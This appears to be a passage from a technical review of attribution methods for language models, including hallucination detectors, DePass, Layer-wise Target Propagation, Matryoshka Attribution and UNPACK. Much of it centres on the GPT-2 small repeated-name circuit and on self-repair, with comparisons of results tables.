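Hu and colleagues trace hallucinations to pieces of text only, with no separate entries for components. They use the AttnLRP version of relevance propagation to score every earlier token for each token of the answer. Let $r_{e,w}$ be the score of earlier token $w$ for output token $e$. The method then builds a graph in four steps:

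1. It cuts the prompt into sentences and the answer into lines.
2. In each fragment it keeps the content words, such as nouns, verbs, names and negations, because words like "the" depend mostly on nearby grammar.
3. It scores each earlier fragment $s_j$ as a source for a fragment $s_i$ of the answer.
4. It links $s_i$ to its highest-scoring sources.

With $C_i$ for the content words of $s_i$, the score in the third step is

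$$W_{i,j} = \max_{w \in s_j} \frac{1}{|C_i|} \sum_{e \in C_i} r_{e,w}$$

Taking the maximum keeps one important word from disappearing in a long fragment, but the fragment scores no longer add up to the model's output. A sentence with ten words scoring 0.05 each gets 0.05, half the score of a sentence with a single word scoring 0.1, even though it contributed five times as much in total.

A small language model with 124 million parameters, already trained to judge whether two texts agree, then receives each fragment of the answer with the text of its sources and labels the fragment as supported or hallucinated. If the proportion of hallucinated fragments exceeds an adjustable threshold, the detector flags the whole answer.

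The next table compares F1 scores, in percent, with those of two other detectors. SEP applies a linear classifier to hidden states. LRP4RAG also uses relevance propagation but summarises the resulting scores over the whole answer.

| Dataset and model | SEP | LRP4RAG | Reasoning graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-7B | 66.3 | 73.5 | 76.6 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-13B | 71.6 | 75.9 | 81.8 |
| Dolly, Qwen2.5-3B | 78.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
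| Dolly, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.0 | 80.8 | 89.7 |

These scores are not directly comparable with TPA's, because the two studies selected and labelled their answers differently.

To test faithfulness, Hu and colleagues masked or restored fragments in order of relevance for 100 samples. This changed the model's output much more than masking or restoring fragments in random order. The links therefore contain information about what influenced an answer, although random order is an easy baseline to beat.

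The detector's accuracy is weaker evidence for Hu and colleagues' explanation of hallucinations, which is that a model hallucinates when it treats meaningful content like connecting words and relies on its own recent output instead of the passages. The small language model receives the text of the fragments, so it can detect a contradiction by comparing them, whatever caused the contradiction. In tests, the detector worked best with 15 sources per fragment, which can be much of the text in a short prompt. Choosing the 15 sources by ordinary text similarity instead would show how much the relevance scores help.

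### The sesame-milk sentence under each detector

Hu and colleagues published the graph for the sesame-milk sentence. The entries for ReDeEP and TPA are what their formulas would produce.

| Detector | Output for the sentence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | A context score and a knowledge score for each word | Whether the feed-forward blocks responded to the passages or the question |
| TPA | Seven shares for each word, averaged with those of other sentences | The same, and also which sentence led to the verdict |
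| Reasoning graph | Links to passage 1, passage 3 and earlier lines of the answer | Whether the recipe came from stored knowledge |

If ReDeEP's account is right, "grinding" and "powder" should have high knowledge scores and low context scores. TPA might assign these words a large feed-forward share, but that share would be equally consistent with a feed-forward block responding to "sesame milk" in passage 1.

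Hu and colleagues treat the graph as a sign of hallucination because the sentence cites passage 2 but draws on other text. That is good evidence that the citation is wrong, but it doesn't show that the recipe lacks support. Passage 1 mentions sesame milk, so it would probably have influenced a fully supported sentence too.

### Accurate detectors and doubtful causes

A detector can use any signal that differs between supported and hallucinated answers, even if the signal doesn't cause hallucinations and changes direction from one model to another. A large share for the final normalisation on numerals indicated a hallucination in Llama-2-7B but a supported answer in Llama-2-13B. Lu and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own trained classifier. Separate classifiers work for detection, but the reversal makes it unlikely that a large normalisation share causes hallucinations in general.

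The feed-forward explanation has a similar problem. Dassen and colleagues studied whether citations in long reports pointed to the right document, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In both models, feed-forward blocks produced longer vectors for correct citations than for wrong ones. They suggest that stored knowledge can help confirm what the documents say. Strong feed-forward activity is therefore not by itself a sign of error. This does not refute ReDeEP, because a vector's length differs from its effect on the prediction, and choosing a citation number differs from stating a fact. ReDeEP's two scores also transferred poorly to citations, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.67 depending on the model and classifier. Perplexity alone reached 0.64 and 0.67.

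*InterpDetect* shows most clearly that accurate detection does not establish a cause. It applies ReDeEP's explanation to questions about finance and computes similar scores inside Qwen3-0.6b, a very small model. Classifiers that use these scores also detect hallucinations in GPT-4.1-mini's answers. Qwen's feed-forward blocks cannot have caused what GPT-4.1-mini wrote, so the scores must reflect something about the text itself, such as how surprising it is given the documents.

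Finding the cause requires changing the model that wrote the answer, or its input. For the sesame sentence, one could delete the mention of sesame milk from passage 1 and recompute the probability of "grinding", then restore the passage and weaken the late feed-forward blocks instead. If each change lowered the probability, the passage probably triggered stored knowledge. A list with separate entries for documents and feed-forward blocks cannot show this interaction.

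## One procedure applied to tokens, heads and neurons

ReDeEP and TPA use different formulas for documents and feed-forward blocks, which makes their scores hard to compare. *DePass* (short for "decomposed forward pass") describes a single procedure that can split a hidden state by input token, attention head or neuron. It reports tests on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

### Four starting splits

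The procedure starts from any set of vectors that add up to the hidden state at each position after some layer:

$$x_i^l = \sum_{m=1}^{M} x_{i,m}^l$$

It then carries these parts through the remaining layers, with the attention weights, normalisation scales and neuron activations frozen. The attention step is the same as in Oh and Schuler's token-wise split and turns each part into $u_{i,m}^{l+1}$. The part then gets a share of each neuron's output:

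$$x_{i,m}^{l+1} = u_{i,m}^{l+1} + \sum_n \pi_{i,m,n}\, g_{i,n}\, w_n$$

Here $g_{i,n}$ is the stored activation of neuron $n$, $w_n$ is its output vector, and $\pi_{i,m,n}$ is the fraction that the softmax rule assigns to part $m$. At the end, multiplying each part by a word's output row gives scores that sum to that word's logit.

The four versions of DePass differ only in the starting split.

| Version | Starting point | Parts |
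|---|---|---|
| Token | The embedding | One per input token |
| Head | A chosen attention block | One per head in that block, and one for everything already in the stream |
| Neuron | A chosen feed-forward block | One per neuron in that block, and one for everything already in the stream |
| Subspace | After a chosen layer | The share of the hidden state that lies along chosen directions, and the rest |

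### Effects through later layers

Direct logit attribution scores a head only by what its output adds directly to the logit. DePass also includes what that output contributes after later heads copy it and later neurons transform it.

The two-token ReLU network shows the difference. At position 2, the stream holds $(0,1)$ from the embedding, which adds −1 to the neuron's input, and $(1,\ 0.5)$ from the head, which adds 1.5. Since $\exp(1.5) \approx 4.48$ and $\exp(-1) \approx 0.37$, the softmax rule gives the head 92% of the neuron's contribution of 3. Adding the head's direct contribution of 1 brings its score to 3.77.

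| Part | Direct contribution | Full score, frozen slope | Full score, DePass | Fall in logit when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding at position 2 | 0 | −6 | 0.23 | −6 |
| Attention head | 1 | 10 | 3.77 | 4 |

DePass almost exactly predicts the effect of removing the head. But it gives the embedding a small positive score, even though removing the embedding would raise the logit by 6. Using the frozen slope gives the right score for the embedding but a badly wrong one for the head.

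Head scores from different layers should not be added together, because if a head in layer 20 copies something that a head in layer 5 wrote, both scores include it. The scores add up to the logit only within one starting split, whereas direct contributions add up to it across the whole network.

### Removing and keeping tokens

*DePass* tests the token version on two kinds of prompt. Known 1000 contains unfinished factual statements, such as "Audible.com is owned by". In the repeated-name task, a prompt might mention Eleanor and Deanna and then describe Eleanor giving a watermelon to someone, so the right answer is "Deanna".

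The researchers deleted the highest-scoring tokens, or kept only those, and measured how far the probability of the right answer changed. They compared DePass with three gradient methods and three attention methods, including integrated gradients and attention rollout. In Llama-2-13b-chat, deleting DePass's top tokens had a substantially larger effect on both tasks. When the researchers kept only the top tokens, all the methods did about equally well, with the attention methods slightly ahead.

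The keeping test is hard to pass on such short prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, keeping the best half of the tokens in Known 1000 still changed the answer's probability by 82%, probably because the remaining words no longer formed a sentence. The comparison also left out DecompX and AttnLRP, which would have been stronger baselines than raw attention.

### The cost of non-negative shares

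The softmax rule assumes that no part lowers a neuron's activation. A token's total score can still be negative, because a neuron's output may lower the logit.

The researchers compared this rule with two others on Known 1000. One subtracts the smallest part's value from every part and divides by the total, so its shares are never negative either. The other divides the activation linearly among the parts, apparently like the ratio rule in DecompX, and allows negative shares. The table gives the change in the answer's probability in percent.

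| Rule | Top 10% removed | Top 20% removed | Top 50% kept | Top 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.8 | 87.1 | 81.6 | 43.5 |
| Subtract the minimum | 64.8 | 73.6 | 87.7 | 54.9 |
| Linear | 59.4 | 66.8 | 92.3 | 71.6 |

High values are better in the first two columns and low values in the last two, so softmax does best in every column. This may be because it never gives a part more than the neuron's whole output. In the two-token network, the linear rules split an output worth 3 into shares of 12 and −9, and such large opposing shares could make rankings noisy in a deep model. But these results come from one model and one set of short factual prompts, in which few words are evidence against the answer.

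The rule also makes a part's score depend on how finely the rest of the hidden state is divided. In a prompt about the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, the three pieces of "Darrieux" score 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36 as separate parts, a total of 6.05, but the word scores 4.12 as a single part. With a linear rule, the two figures would be the same.

The problem is worse with thousands of parts. A feed-forward block in Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons, so the neuron version starts with 11,009 parts, counting the rest of the stream. Suppose a later neuron has an input of 2 that comes entirely from the rest of the stream. The rest of the stream gets a weight of $\exp(2) \approx 7.4$ and each of the 11,008 neurons gets $\exp(0) = 1$, so the neurons together get 99.9% of the credit despite contributing nothing. Their ranking doesn't change because they all get the same amount, but the scores no longer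 measure how much each neuron contributed.

### Finding misleading words in a prompt

DePass can also split a hidden state's value along any chosen direction, such as one a classifier uses to detect false statements. *DePass* uses this to find misleading words in prompts from two datasets. Prompts from CounterFact, a collection of facts paired with false alternatives, included a false sentence before the question, such as one saying that a Korean speaker's mother tongue is French. Prompts from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, included a false statement and two possible answers.

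An earlier method, TACS, trains classifiers on hidden states and removes the tokens at positions the classifiers flag as untruthful. DePass uses the same classifiers but traces the untruthful signal at those positions back to the input tokens that supplied it, then removes as many tokens as TACS does. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the six models.

| Dataset and model | No added text | False text | TACS | DePass |
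|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Llama-2-7b | 57.52 | 10.16 | 25.68 | 43.13 |
| CounterFact, Llama-3.1-8b | 60.63 | 3.30 | 16.03 | 59.16 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2-1.5B | 44.04 | 3.51 | 17.75 | 43.32 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2-7B | 39.43 | 6.54 | 23.91 | 29.68 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-2-7b | 66.10 | 33.05 | 43.57 | 46.51 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8b | 83.60 | 70.26 | 71.48 | 76.62 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2-1.5B | 71.24 | 46.14 | 60.10 | 51.90 |
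| TruthfulQA, Qwen2-7B | 77.23 | 47.25 | 68.42 | 64.87 |

On CounterFact, DePass beat TACS for all six models. The two methods share their classifiers and remove equally many tokens, so this is good evidence that the difference between source positions and input tokens matters in practice. On TruthfulQA, DePass led by only 2 to 5 points for the four Llama models and did worse than TACS for both Qwen2 models. The paper doesn't explain why. Qwen2-1.5B's score of 51.90% is barely better than guessing between two possible answers.

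Deleting the whole false sentence would restore the accuracy in the first column, so the method is useful mainly when nobody knows which text is false.

The same calculation works for features, the interpretable directions that a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to find them) extracts from hidden states. One such feature in Llama-3.1-8B responds to climate change. In a sentence about climate change and city planning, its value at the word "environmental" is 7.5. The word "climate", 21 tokens earlier, contributes 9.4 to this value, and "environmental" itself contributes −0.7.

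### Masking heads and neurons

To test the component versions of DePass, the researchers set the outputs of the highest- or lowest-scoring heads and neurons to zero and measured accuracy on CounterFact and the repeated-name task. They compared DePass's scores with scores based on the length of a component's output, the size of a neuron's activation, and attribution patching, which multiplies activations by gradients. Zeroing DePass's top-scoring components reduced accuracy more sharply than zeroing the other methods' top-scoring components, and zeroing its lowest-scoring components reduced accuracy less than zeroing theirs.

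The test didn't compare DePass with direct logit attribution, so it doesn't show how much DePass gains by following a component's output through later layers. For one feed-forward block of Llama-2-7B, DePass took 7 seconds, while ablating neurons one at a time took 321 seconds.

The evidence for the subspace version consists mostly of examples. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise a prompt's language, then split the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B after layer 15 into a language part, which lies along the classifier's directions, and a non-language part, which is the rest. For a question about a Dutch mathematician's native language, the non-language part led to "Dutch" or "Holland" whether the prompt was in English, French or German. The language part led to common words such as "nicht" in German. The results were less consistent in Qwen2-7B. For a question about the city where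 Charles Pillsbury died, the non-language part led to "Minneapolis" in French, German and Spanish, but to "order" and "aug" in English.

### Sending one vector backwards

DePass has to carry every part forward, which is slow when there are many. A fully linear frozen network allows a shortcut. If a matrix $B$ describes everything that later layers do to a part $x$, and $w$ is the output row for the predicted word, then

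$$w \cdot (Bx) = (B^\top w) \cdot x$$

Sending $w$ backwards through the network once gives $B^\top w$, and each part's score is then its dot product with this vector, however many parts there are. DePass cannot use this shortcut because its softmax makes each part's share depend on all the others.

On passages from SQuAD v2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, Jantsch and colleagues' method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, took 129 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B, while DePass took 5,452 seconds. By default, Layer-wise Target Propagation also credits the queries and keys that set a head's attention weights and the gates that scale a neuron's value. The queries and keys each get a quarter of a head's credit and the values get half, while a gated neuron's credit is split equally between gate and value.

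Jantsch and colleagues tested token scores by replacing token embeddings with zeros. The table gives the area under the probability curve when only the top tokens remain, minus the area when they are removed, so higher values are better.

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
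| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

These results are much less favourable to DePass than those its developers reported. Average attention beat DePass on all three datasets, and DePass did worse than random order on film reviews. But the results vary by model. With Qwen3-4B, DePass scored 20.50 on Known 1000, ahead of Layer-wise Target Propagation at 15.83.

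Frozen attention probably doesn't explain the failure on film reviews. In separate runs, Jantsch and colleagues varied how much credit went to steering. Their method scored 38.26 on IMDb with the default settings and still scored 27.44 when all credit went through the values, which amounts to freezing attention and gates. The softmax rule is a more likely cause, because reviews often contain words that contradict the overall verdict, and a rule that gives neurons no negative shares may rank those words too high.

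For components, credit for steering matters far more. On the repeated-name task, the score was 87.74 with the default settings but only 30.04 with all credit on the values. This makes sense for a task in which some heads mainly influence where later heads attend. The best setting they tried kept the default split for heads but gave 90% of each gated neuron's credit to the gate, and scored 153.37. (Scores can exceed 100 because a few well-chosen components may make the answer more likely than the whole model does.)

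With default settings, Layer-wise Target Propagation ranked heads and neurons better than attribution patching on Known 1000, scoring 123.50 against 81.39. On the repeated-name task, it was slightly better, at 86.87 against 84.39, but ranking heads by the size of their activations scored higher than both, at 92.92. The comparison did not include DePass's component scores.

As a further check, the researchers replaced the output of each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads with that head's output on a different prompt. The measured effects of these replacements had a correlation of 0.80 with the method's scores, and the two rankings shared 14 of their top 20 heads.

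The method does well on these tests even though its scores don't sum to the logit. The way it handles the attention softmax loses about 2.3% of the logit in each layer, and by the time it reaches the embeddings, the sum of the token scores differs from the logit by 73% of the logit's size on average. DePass did worse on most of these tests, although its scores sum exactly to the logit.

### Learning which components to keep

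*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a score for each component so that the highest-scoring ones preserve the model's behaviour by themselves. It does not divide the logit.

Training uses pairs of prompts with different answers, such as two versions of a sentence with different names. Each component $c$ has a weight $\alpha_c$ between 0 and 1 that mixes the output it computes in the current run, $h_c$, with its stored output on the contrasting prompt, $h_c'$:

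$$\tilde h_c = \alpha_c\, h_c + (1 - \alpha_c)\, h_c', \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-s_c - b_k)}$$

Each training step picks a random budget $k$ and sets $b_k$ so that the weights add up to $k$. It then runs the altered model and adjusts the scores $s_c$ to favour the original answer. For example, with scores of 2, 0 and −1, a budget of 1 gives weights of 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10, while a budget of 2 gives 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41. Larger budgets raise every weight without changing the order, so the set for a larger budget contains the sets for all smaller ones.

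The model's parameters stay fixed, but attention and activations respond to every change. The scores can therefore reflect steering and interactions between components that freezing attention and activations would hide.

Arora and colleagues used a public benchmark with 12 combinations of task and model, including the repeated-name task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The components are attention heads, whole feed-forward blocks and the input. The benchmark keeps the outputs of the top components and replaces those of the rest with their outputs on the contrasting prompt. The first score in the table is the fraction of the model's logit difference between the two answers that remains, averaged over set sizes. Compactness is how often the right answer still has the higher logit, with more weight on small sets.

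| Method | Logit difference kept | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP, frozen attention | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP, attention unfrozen | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Node Pruning (learned) | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| DBM (learned) | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka attribution (learned) | 2.06 | 0.48 |

RelP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, is the only one here that fully freezes attention, and it ranks second to last. Unfreezing attention helps a little, and AttnLRP's equal split helps much more. The two older learned methods each train for one set size. Retraining them for many sizes improved their results but took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka attribution, and they still did not match it.

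The size of the advantage from learning depends on the measure. A value of 2.06 means the selected components produce, on average, about twice the whole model's logit difference, because the method leaves out components that favour the other answer. The method therefore finds components that exaggerate the behaviour, and trains on the same quantity the benchmark scores. Arora and colleagues point out that this measure has no upper limit and depends mostly on large sets, which is why they added compactness. On compactness, integrated gradients is almost as good.

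A version without learning shows the same pattern. On average, the first training step gives a reweighted form of integrated gradients, and the version that never adapts its mask scores 1.33 and 0.47. Learning adds a lot to the logit difference but almost nothing to compactness. Choosing small budgets more often during training improves compactness but makes the logit difference somewhat worse.

The gap is wider for single neurons. On eight grammar and arithmetic tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, Matryoshka attribution kept an average logit difference of 6.22, compared with 1.63 for AttnLRP and 1.47 for integrated gradients. In the benchmark's coarser test, learned scores and the weaker gradient scores differed clearly for feed-forward blocks but not for attention heads. Both results suggest that feed-forward blocks are harder to score well.

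Some learned rankings carry over between tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same two heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16, rank highly for subtraction, addition and a task about months.

Learned scores only rank components. Adding 5 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged, so the scores cannot show how much of a logit came from a particular head. Arora and colleagues argue that this exempts their method from the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which covers scores that have to add up. The method needs contrasting prompts and gives one ranking for a whole task, whereas DePass and Layer-wise Target Propagation can score a single prompt.

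The benchmark comparison included neither of those two methods. RelP's poor result is only indirect evidence about DePass, because RelP splits a neuron's output using the ratio rule, while DePass uses softmax. Testing DePass's head scores on the same benchmark would show whether its rule for neurons makes up for frozen attention.

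## The repeated-name task: from components back to tokens

The tests of *DePass* and several later methods included the repeated-name task. It is good for comparing splits because researchers already know much about how one model solves it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified which attention heads GPT-2 small uses to continue prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". The right answer is "Alice", the name that occurs only once. The paper calls the task indirect object identification because the recipient of the drink is the indirect object.

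GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. On 100,000 prompts built from templates, it ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. Most of the results below concern this logit difference.

### Twenty-six heads in seven groups

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a prompt and on a control prompt with three different names, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Carol gave a drink to". Then they replaced one head's output with its output on the control prompt, but only along a chosen path, such as the direct path to the logits or the path into the queries of certain later heads. They kept all other heads' outputs at their original values while computing what arrived at the end of that path. If the logit difference fell, the path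 mattered for the task.

This led them to 26 heads:

| Group | Heads | Active at | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | The token after the first "Bob" | Record that "Bob" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | The second "Bob" | Attend to the first "Bob" and record where it was |
| Induction heads | 4 | The second "Bob" | Attend to the token after the first "Bob", to the same effect |
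| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The last position | Read the second "Bob" and steer the name movers away from "Bob" |
| Name movers | 3 | The last position | Attend to "Alice" and copy it |
| Negative name movers | 2 | The last position | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | The last position | Copy the answer if the name movers are missing |

The evidence that name movers copy names is strong. On average, they put 59% of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues also applied each name mover's value and output matrices directly to the hidden states of names. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

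The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "Bob") put about half of their attention on the second "Bob". They pass on two signals, one for the position of the first "Bob" and one for the name itself. To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts with different names or a different name order. The logit difference was approximately

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

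where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 if the two names are swapped. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect. What the name movers learn from the second "Bob" is mostly where not to look.

When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on control prompts, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. But the circuit is incomplete. Removing certain sets of heads affects the circuit and the full model differently, and a search for such sets found gaps as large as 3.09. They also left the feed-forward blocks in place, and GPT-2 small can't do the task without them.

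### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check that they had found every copying head. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little before now copied the name, and eight of these make up the backup group in the table.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the backup heads' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not compensate for the removal, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

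The backup heads do only part of the repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it to the two negative name movers. These heads suppress names that earlier heads have copied, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are removed.

Such self-repair also occurs in ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as the change in the logit after removing a head, minus the change in that head's direct contribution. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They measured it for single heads in several model families and found that it is usually incomplete and varies greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeds the head's contribution, so removing the head improves the prediction.

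Some of this compensation happens without spare heads. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that the final normalisation makes up for about 30% of a removed head's direct contribution by scaling up what is left. Neurons that partly cancel a head's output also reduce the effect of removing it. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Even the backup name movers may not be dedicated spares, since Rushing and Nanda saw them copying names in other text with nothing removed.

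The size of a head's direct contribution is therefore weak evidence of whether the model depends on it. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone as an irrelevant head, so no score computed from these quantities can tell them apart. Their method first removes the name movers, then ranks the remaining heads by how much their ablation effects have grown. It separated the eight backup heads from the rest with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the AUC was about 0.40, so the backup heads seem to respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

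Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the search for circuits, because a few heads usually have much larger effects than the rest and would still stand out if later components repaired part of the damage. Their argument is reasonable for ordinary text, but on the repeated-name task later components repair nearly all of the damage.

### The second "Bob" in each split

Self-repair makes it hard to tell how much a head matters. Some of the influence in the circuit also appears in neither split, as a simplified name mover shows.

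Suppose the name mover attends only to "Alice" and the first "Bob". Full attention to "Alice" would add 5 to the logit difference, and full attention to "Bob" would subtract 5. At first, both names have an attention score of 2, so the weights are equal and the head adds nothing to the difference. An S-inhibition head that attends to the second "Bob" then changes the name mover's query, raising the score of "Alice" to 3 and lowering that of "Bob" to 1. The weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the name mover now adds $4.4 - 0.6 = 3.8$ to the logit difference.

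| Split | Parts of the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Component-wise | Name mover 3.8, S-inhibition head 0 |
| Token-wise, frozen attention | "Alice" 4.4, first "Bob" −0.6, second "Bob" 0 |

Without the second "Bob", the logit difference would be zero. The component-wise split identifies the head that copies the answer, but it doesn't show that the second "Bob" determines which name the head copies. The token-wise split has an entry for the second "Bob", but its value is zero.

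In GPT-2 small, the second "Bob" would usually get some credit even with frozen attention, because the S-inhibition heads move information from that token to the last position. But this credit only measures how much the heads' output directly raises or lowers the names' logits. It leaves out how much that output changes where the name movers attend.

One can also see what is missing by writing out the paths through a small network. Ferrando and colleagues do this for a model with one attention head in each of two layers and no feed-forward blocks. With frozen attention and no normalisation, and with $O^1$ and $O^2$ for what the heads do to the embeddings $x$, the logits are

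$$z = W_U x + W_U O^1 x + W_U O^2 x + W_U O^2 O^1 x$$

Each term starts at the input tokens and lists the heads it passes through, so the sum combines both splits. However, the first head can affect the second only through the second head's values, in the last term. Its effects on the second head's queries and keys are part of the fixed attention weights, so the sum doesn't show them separately.

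Lists of components often omit positions as well. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing methods for assuming that a circuit is the same at every position. Wang and colleagues counted each head separately at each position, which matters here because the duplicate-token heads act at the second "Bob".

Editing the prompt tests repetition more directly. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the right name, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name.

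### Credit along queries, keys and values

UNPACK, the backward method of Chen and colleagues, follows all three routes into a head. It runs the model once and then works in four steps:

1. Each component gets its direct contribution to the logit, or to a logit difference, as its initial credit.
2. A head's credit goes to its source positions, and a feed-forward block's credit goes to its neurons, according to how much each pushed in the credited direction.
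3. Each source position or neuron passes its credit to the earlier components that produced its inputs.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until all the credit has reached the embeddings.

At a head, the third step splits each source position's credit into three equal parts, for the query, the key and the value. Within each part, the credit that an earlier component receives is proportional to one of these scores:

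$$\text{query: } (W_Q \hat c_i)\cdot k_j \qquad \text{key: } q_i \cdot (W_K \hat c_j) \qquad \text{value: } (W_V \hat c_j)\cdot v_j$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the component's output at position $i$ after the frozen normalisation. The attention score is a product of query and key, but if we hold one fixed, it becomes a sum over the components whose outputs make up the other.

In the example, "Alice" has a credit of 4.4, and a third of it, 1.47, goes to the query. The S-inhibition head supplied 1 of the 3 units in the attention score of "Alice", so it gets 0.49. The first "Bob" passes −0.2 to the query. The head supplied −1 of that token's total attention score of 1, so its share is −100% of −0.2, or +0.2. In total, the head gets 0.69, which UNPACK can pass on to the second "Bob". That is better than zero but far below 3.8, the amount by which the logit difference would fall without the second "Bob".

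The second of these divisions gives the components shares of 200% and −100%. Multiplied over many layers, such shares could grow without bound. To prevent this, UNPACK never divides by less than 80% of the sum of the absolute contributions, which changes the shares here to 83% and −42%. The credit then no longer adds up exactly to the logit, but some limit is necessary. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the token scores passed a removal test on 53% of 15 prompts, about the same as chance. With a limit of 20% or more, they passed on all 15.

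Another problem is that a source position with no attention weight passes on no credit. The more completely the S-inhibition heads suppress attention to the first "Bob", the less credit they get through that position for doing so.

### Ablations, known links and removed tokens

Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK in three ways. First, they scored how strongly each component influences later heads and feed-forward blocks. For heads, the influence score is the spread of the component's contributions to the attention scores, because adding the same amount to every attention score leaves the attention weights unchanged. They then subtracted the component's output from the inputs of all later attention blocks, or all later feed-forward blocks, and measured the rise in perplexity.

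In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the scores ranked each layer's components in much the same order as the ablations did. The average rank correlation within a layer was between 0.72 and 0.86 for attention and between 0.86 and 0.96 for feed-forward blocks. The researchers chose only five components per layer, spread over the range of scores, which probably makes high correlations easier to get. The test also does not evaluate how UNPACK divides credit, because it uses influence scores computed before the backward pass begins.

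The second test started the backward pass at heads in the GPT-2 small circuit and checked whether UNPACK found the heads that feed them. For 100 prompts, the table shows how often it found at least one head from the expected group, and the median rank of that group's highest-ranked head among all earlier heads. The ranks in the last column include heads in layer 0, the first layer, which the other two columns leave out.

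| Later heads and branch | Earlier heads | Found (%) | Median rank | Rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, query | S-inhibition | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Name movers, key | S-inhibition | 48 | 10 | 21 |
| S-inhibition, value | Duplicate-token | 95 | 1 | 1 |
| S-inhibition, value | Induction | 96 | 2 | 5 |
| Induction, key | Previous-token | 98 | 3 | 7 |

Wang and colleagues had already established the links in every row except the second by path patching. The second row serves as a check, because the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers by changing their queries. UNPACK ranks these heads first among the influences on the queries but only tenth among the influences on the keys. A list of direct contributions or a single score per token cannot show this difference.

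For the third test, Chen and colleagues applied Achtibat and colleagues' test with two removal orders to 300 sentences. They compared UNPACK with AttnLRP, with CP-LRP (the variant that freezes attention), and with the method from Ferrando and Voita's *Information Flow Routes* (2024). That method also holds attention weights fixed, and its token scores are never negative.

| Method | Area between curves | Sentences with positive area (%) |
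|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99 |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99 |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91 |
| Random order | −0.001 | 49 |

UNPACK and Information Flow Routes are practically tied. Information Flow Routes does not trace queries or keys, and it gives a token the same score no matter which next word is being explained. Its good result suggests that, on ordinary sentences, tracing what determines attention does little to improve a method's result on this test.

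The two relevance methods were also sensitive to the choice of target. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, and AttnLRP passed the test on only 6% of examples when the target was a raw logit without the vocabulary's average subtracted.

### Credit for the second "Bob"

The circuit implies that the second "Bob" should count against predicting "Bob". But it is also a copy of the name, and copying counts in favour. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues used control prompts in which a third name, "Carol" in the example above, replaces the second "Bob". The credit "Carol" gets for predicting "Carol" measures copying without suppression. The credit it gets for predicting "Bob" measures how much a name in that position contributes to predicting a different name.

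| Credit, as % of all positive credit | UNPACK | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Information Flow Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "Bob", for "Bob" | 22.2 | 43.7 | 51.9 | 11.2 |
| Second "Bob", for "Bob" | 7.3 | 2.1 | 26.2 | 4.8 |
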